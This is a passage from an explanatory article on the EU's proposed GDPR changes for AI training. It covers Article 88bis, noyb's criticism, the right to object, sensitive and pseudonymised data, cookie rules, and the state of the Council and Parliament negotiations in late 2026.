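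The court therefore treated the opt-out as one of several reasons why the training was lawful. An opt-out gives people much less control than informational self-determination as the German Constitutional Court understood it in 1983. It protects people least when someone else has written about them. If a man publicly posts about his sister's illness, she cannot make his post private, and she may not know that it exists. If she objects after the training, her objection can keep her data out of the next model but does not easily remove it from the present one.

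The ruling decided only whether to stop Meta temporarily. It does not bind courts in other member states, and it concerned public posts, not all the data a company might hold about its customers.

### How Article 88c became Article 88bis

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would confirm for all companies that developing and operating an AI system or model can be a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Companies would still have to weigh this interest against the rights of the people concerned, and would need consent where another law expressly requires it. The Commission also listed safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

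Member states changed their position on this rule more than once. In written comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Latvia objected in March that a special rule for AI would depart from the GDPR's technological neutrality. In April, member states explicitly opposed adding the article, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

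The idea returned as a recital in the draft of 21 May, which Tar and Newman (2026) described for the news service MLex. *EU regulations*, a piece in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, objected that relegating the rule to "a mere recital" deprived companies of legal certainty. By October the rule was back in an article, now numbered 88bis.

Latvia makes a good point. The GDPR would expressly name a lender's interest as legitimate if it predicts defaults with an AI system, but not if it predicts them with a table of fixed rules, although the applicant loses just as much control over her data in both cases. The proposed rule also covers the operation of AI, so it applies to much more than the training of large language models.

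Supporters mainly want legal certainty. The law firm Noerr welcomed the Commission's version in principle because it would reduce doubts about the legal basis for AI training. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that AI providers already rely on legitimate interests, but the practice has been legally disputed. A small European company has more reason to worry about this dispute than Meta, which can afford to defend itself in court.

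### The charge of digital expropriation

The campaign group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, criticised the mandate two days after the ambassadors agreed it. noyb (2026) argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* that Article 88bis would let companies use nearly all the data they have collected over decades, including old chats and data about people who have never been customers of an AI company, as long as they use it in the context of AI. Schrems had already warned in September that everything people ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations to use", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

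noyb goes too far when it says that such processing would automatically be lawful. To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to pursue a legitimate aim, need the data for it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Cornelißen explains that the last of these steps remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), on which Article 88bis is based. The recitals of the May draft add that the company should consider what people could reasonably expect and whether the processing benefits them or society. A social network that trains a model on last year's public posts, after telling its users, might pass this test. One that takes private chats from 2009 should normally fail.

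But the company does this weighing itself. An authority or court may examine it years later, when the model is already on the market and hard to retrain. Naming AI as a legitimate interest would also encourage companies to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour, even if the legal test stays the same. noyb's argument is therefore stronger on how companies are likely to apply the proposal than on what its text says.

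The defenders also reply that the mandate preserves people's right to object, which is in Article 21 of the GDPR. noyb answers that the references to this article and to Article 24, which requires technical and organisational measures, add nothing because both apply anyway.

noyb is correct about training based on legitimate interests. Cornelißen, however, reads the mandate as giving people a right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Article 21 currently does not apply when a company relies on a contract. On Cornelißen's reading, a customer might therefore gain the right to object when a shop's AI system analyses her orders as part of a contract.

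The right to object under Article 21 is also weaker than the one in the Commission's Article 88c. The person must give reasons related to her particular situation, and the company can continue processing her data if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests.

| Way to object | Must she give reasons? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's form of 2025 | No | Meta promised to honour every objection |
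| Commission's Article 88c | No | No |
| Article 21 GDPR, to which the mandate refers | Yes | Yes, on compelling grounds |

Someone who objects simply because she doesn't want her holiday photographs in a model would succeed under the first two but might fail under the third. The May draft still mentioned an unconditional right to object, but only among the factors a company should consider when weighing the interests. On this point, the Commission's proposal would have protected people better than the text member states chose.

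### Sensitive and coded data

Large collections of text almost always contain facts about people's health, religion or sex lives, which the GDPR normally protects more strictly than other personal data. The mandate would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in a model's training data incidentally. Cornelißen reports that companies would not be allowed to collect such data on purpose and would have to delete what they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

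The recitals of the May draft would also excuse a company from deleting data if this took a "manifestly disproportionate effort", for example because the company would have to rebuild the model. They exclude data that people type into a finished system, so the exception would not cover what someone tells a chatbot about their depression, though it might cover what they wrote about it in a public forum. The exception is hard to avoid if the EU wants to permit large language models, since nobody can read billions of pages before training. Its weakness is that a company has to delete only the data it identifies, so one that searches carelessly will have less to delete.

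A new Article 25a on pseudonymised data could have a larger effect. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sells the records to an AI company that cannot identify anyone. According to Cornelißen, the records would not be personal data for the AI company under the mandate. The hospital would still need a legal basis for the sale, but a patient could not ask the AI company for a copy of her records or object to its training on them. If the company passed the records to someone who could identify the patient, the GDPR would apply again.

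Member states present this as a clarification of existing case law and have kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, a more cautious approach than the Commission's plan to change it. Rudl (2026) nevertheless reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. Under the mandate, the EDPB would explain how companies must pseudonymise and anonymise data, so the effect of the rules would depend heavily on how strict its guidance is.

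### Access requests and cookie settings

The reform would also affect how people find out what companies do with their data. Cornelißen writes that companies could more easily refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. Some people do send requests mainly to cause work or to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute, but these may be hard to tell from legitimate ones. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam used access requests to defend their rights as workers, which a company might call an unrelated purpose.

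The European Trade Union Institute studied the Commission's proposal and concluded that it would weaken workers' data protection rights, as Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* collection. The same report criticises the Commission for proposing the changes without a comprehensive impact assessment.

One of the Commission's proposals would have given people more control by letting them set their choice about tracking once, for example in the browser, and requiring websites to respect it. Civil society groups welcomed this, but Rudl reports that countries including Germany and France warned of harm to the European economy, and the Council removed it. Under the Council's mandate, people would still answer cookie banners site by site. They could refuse with one click, and a site would have to wait four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had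 proposed six months, and Germany wanted three.

### The negotiations in December 2026

According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a group led by Germany had the mandate taken off the Council's agenda at the end of June to gain more time. More than 30 industry associations had appealed for a delay. Ambassadors discussed another compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. They agreed two weeks later, after strengthening trade secret protection.

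noyb writes that Germany supported the result, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it together with Austria and Estonia. The German government's objections had little to do with AI training. It considered trade secrets too weakly protected, disagreed with parts of the cookie rules and would have liked an impact assessment beforehand. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister, defended the agreement as "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens’ rights", as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

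Parliament has not adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb analysed and graded in *Ranking* (2026). Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, as weakening privacy. In GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the Greens score +17, and the Social Democrats and the Left +12 each. The grades show that Parliament is as divided as the member states were, though they reflect a campaign group's judgement of individual amendments and do not predict a vote.

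Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it start negotiating with the Council, and either side may still give up its wording on Article 22 or Article 88bis. The Council announced that the Irish Presidency would lead the talks, but on that timetable Lithuania will lead them, because Ireland's term ends on 31 December 2026. Until a final text enters into force, the online lender is still bound by the current Article 22, and a company that trains AI on personal data must justify doing so under the current Article 6.
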